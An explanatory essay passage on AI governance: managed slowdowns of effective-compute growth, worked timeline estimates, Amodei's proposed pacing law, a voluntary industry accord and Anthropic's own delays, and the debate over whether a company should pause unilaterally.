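A managed slowdown limits how fast AI improves. Developers keep training, so nobody needs a test result to begin it or an exit condition to end it. Christiano suggested one version in 2023, in which governments would limit how quickly the effective compute of frontier models grows. He thought this would make change more gradual, so that society could adapt more easily and surprises would be less likely.

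Suppose models become dangerous after a thousandfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic's estimates for 2018–2024 imply growth of about 35-fold a year, so without a limit they would get there in about two years:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|
| 35-fold (no limit) | 1.9 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years |
| 4-fold | 5.0 years |
| 2-fold | 10.0 years |

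If everything stopped for two years and then resumed at the old rate, the same rise would take 3.9 years. Limiting growth to about sixfold a year would delay the rise by as much without a pause, and researchers would have steadily better models to study. It would also avoid the sudden restart that Belrose feared, as long as governments kept the limit in place.

The main weakness of a slowdown is that models still reach the dangerous level, only later, even if safety research has failed. A pause with a strict exit condition would continue until somebody solved the safety problem.

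A slowdown also depends on good measurement. A government aiming for sixfold annual growth in effective compute might assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and let developers double their training compute over the same period. If efficiency actually rose tenfold, effective compute would grow 20-fold each year, and the thousandfold rise would take only 2.3 years.

A regulator can reduce both problems by combining the speed limit with thresholds. Amodei moved towards this combination on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. In Parekh's summary, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers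 could block training as well as release. Under the fifth element, a company could not go ahead with a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

That last element is a conditional pause, although Amodei calls it pacing. He was asking Congress for roughly what Anthropic had stopped promising in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's American rivals and outsiders could enforce it. This is consistent with the company's argument that it should not have to stop alone.

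### What had come of it by December?

The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but officials were considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

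Only the first of Amodei's three steps has clearly begun. Anthropic has embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The second step is still an outline for a bill. The third has produced an incident channel between Washington and Beijing, but the channel does not limit training.

Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. Besides delaying its next pretraining run and waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on better ones, it postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. According to Parekh, it moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal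 systems, and would extend the pretraining delay if unsatisfied with its progress by January. Amodei presented these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

There is a dispute over whether the proposed law should override state laws. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points, but thought Anthropic's idea of good safety practice was still woefully inadequate and that the company's example encouraged others to race.

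Some critics want Anthropic to stop without waiting for a law. Häggström calculated that if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, a 14-day wait for each would gain 84 days at most. He supports the strategy SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander opposed it in a recent essay, while Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin defended it. People who worry about the same dangers still disagree about whether a company should pause alone, three years after Anthropic first promised to do so if its safeguards fell behind.
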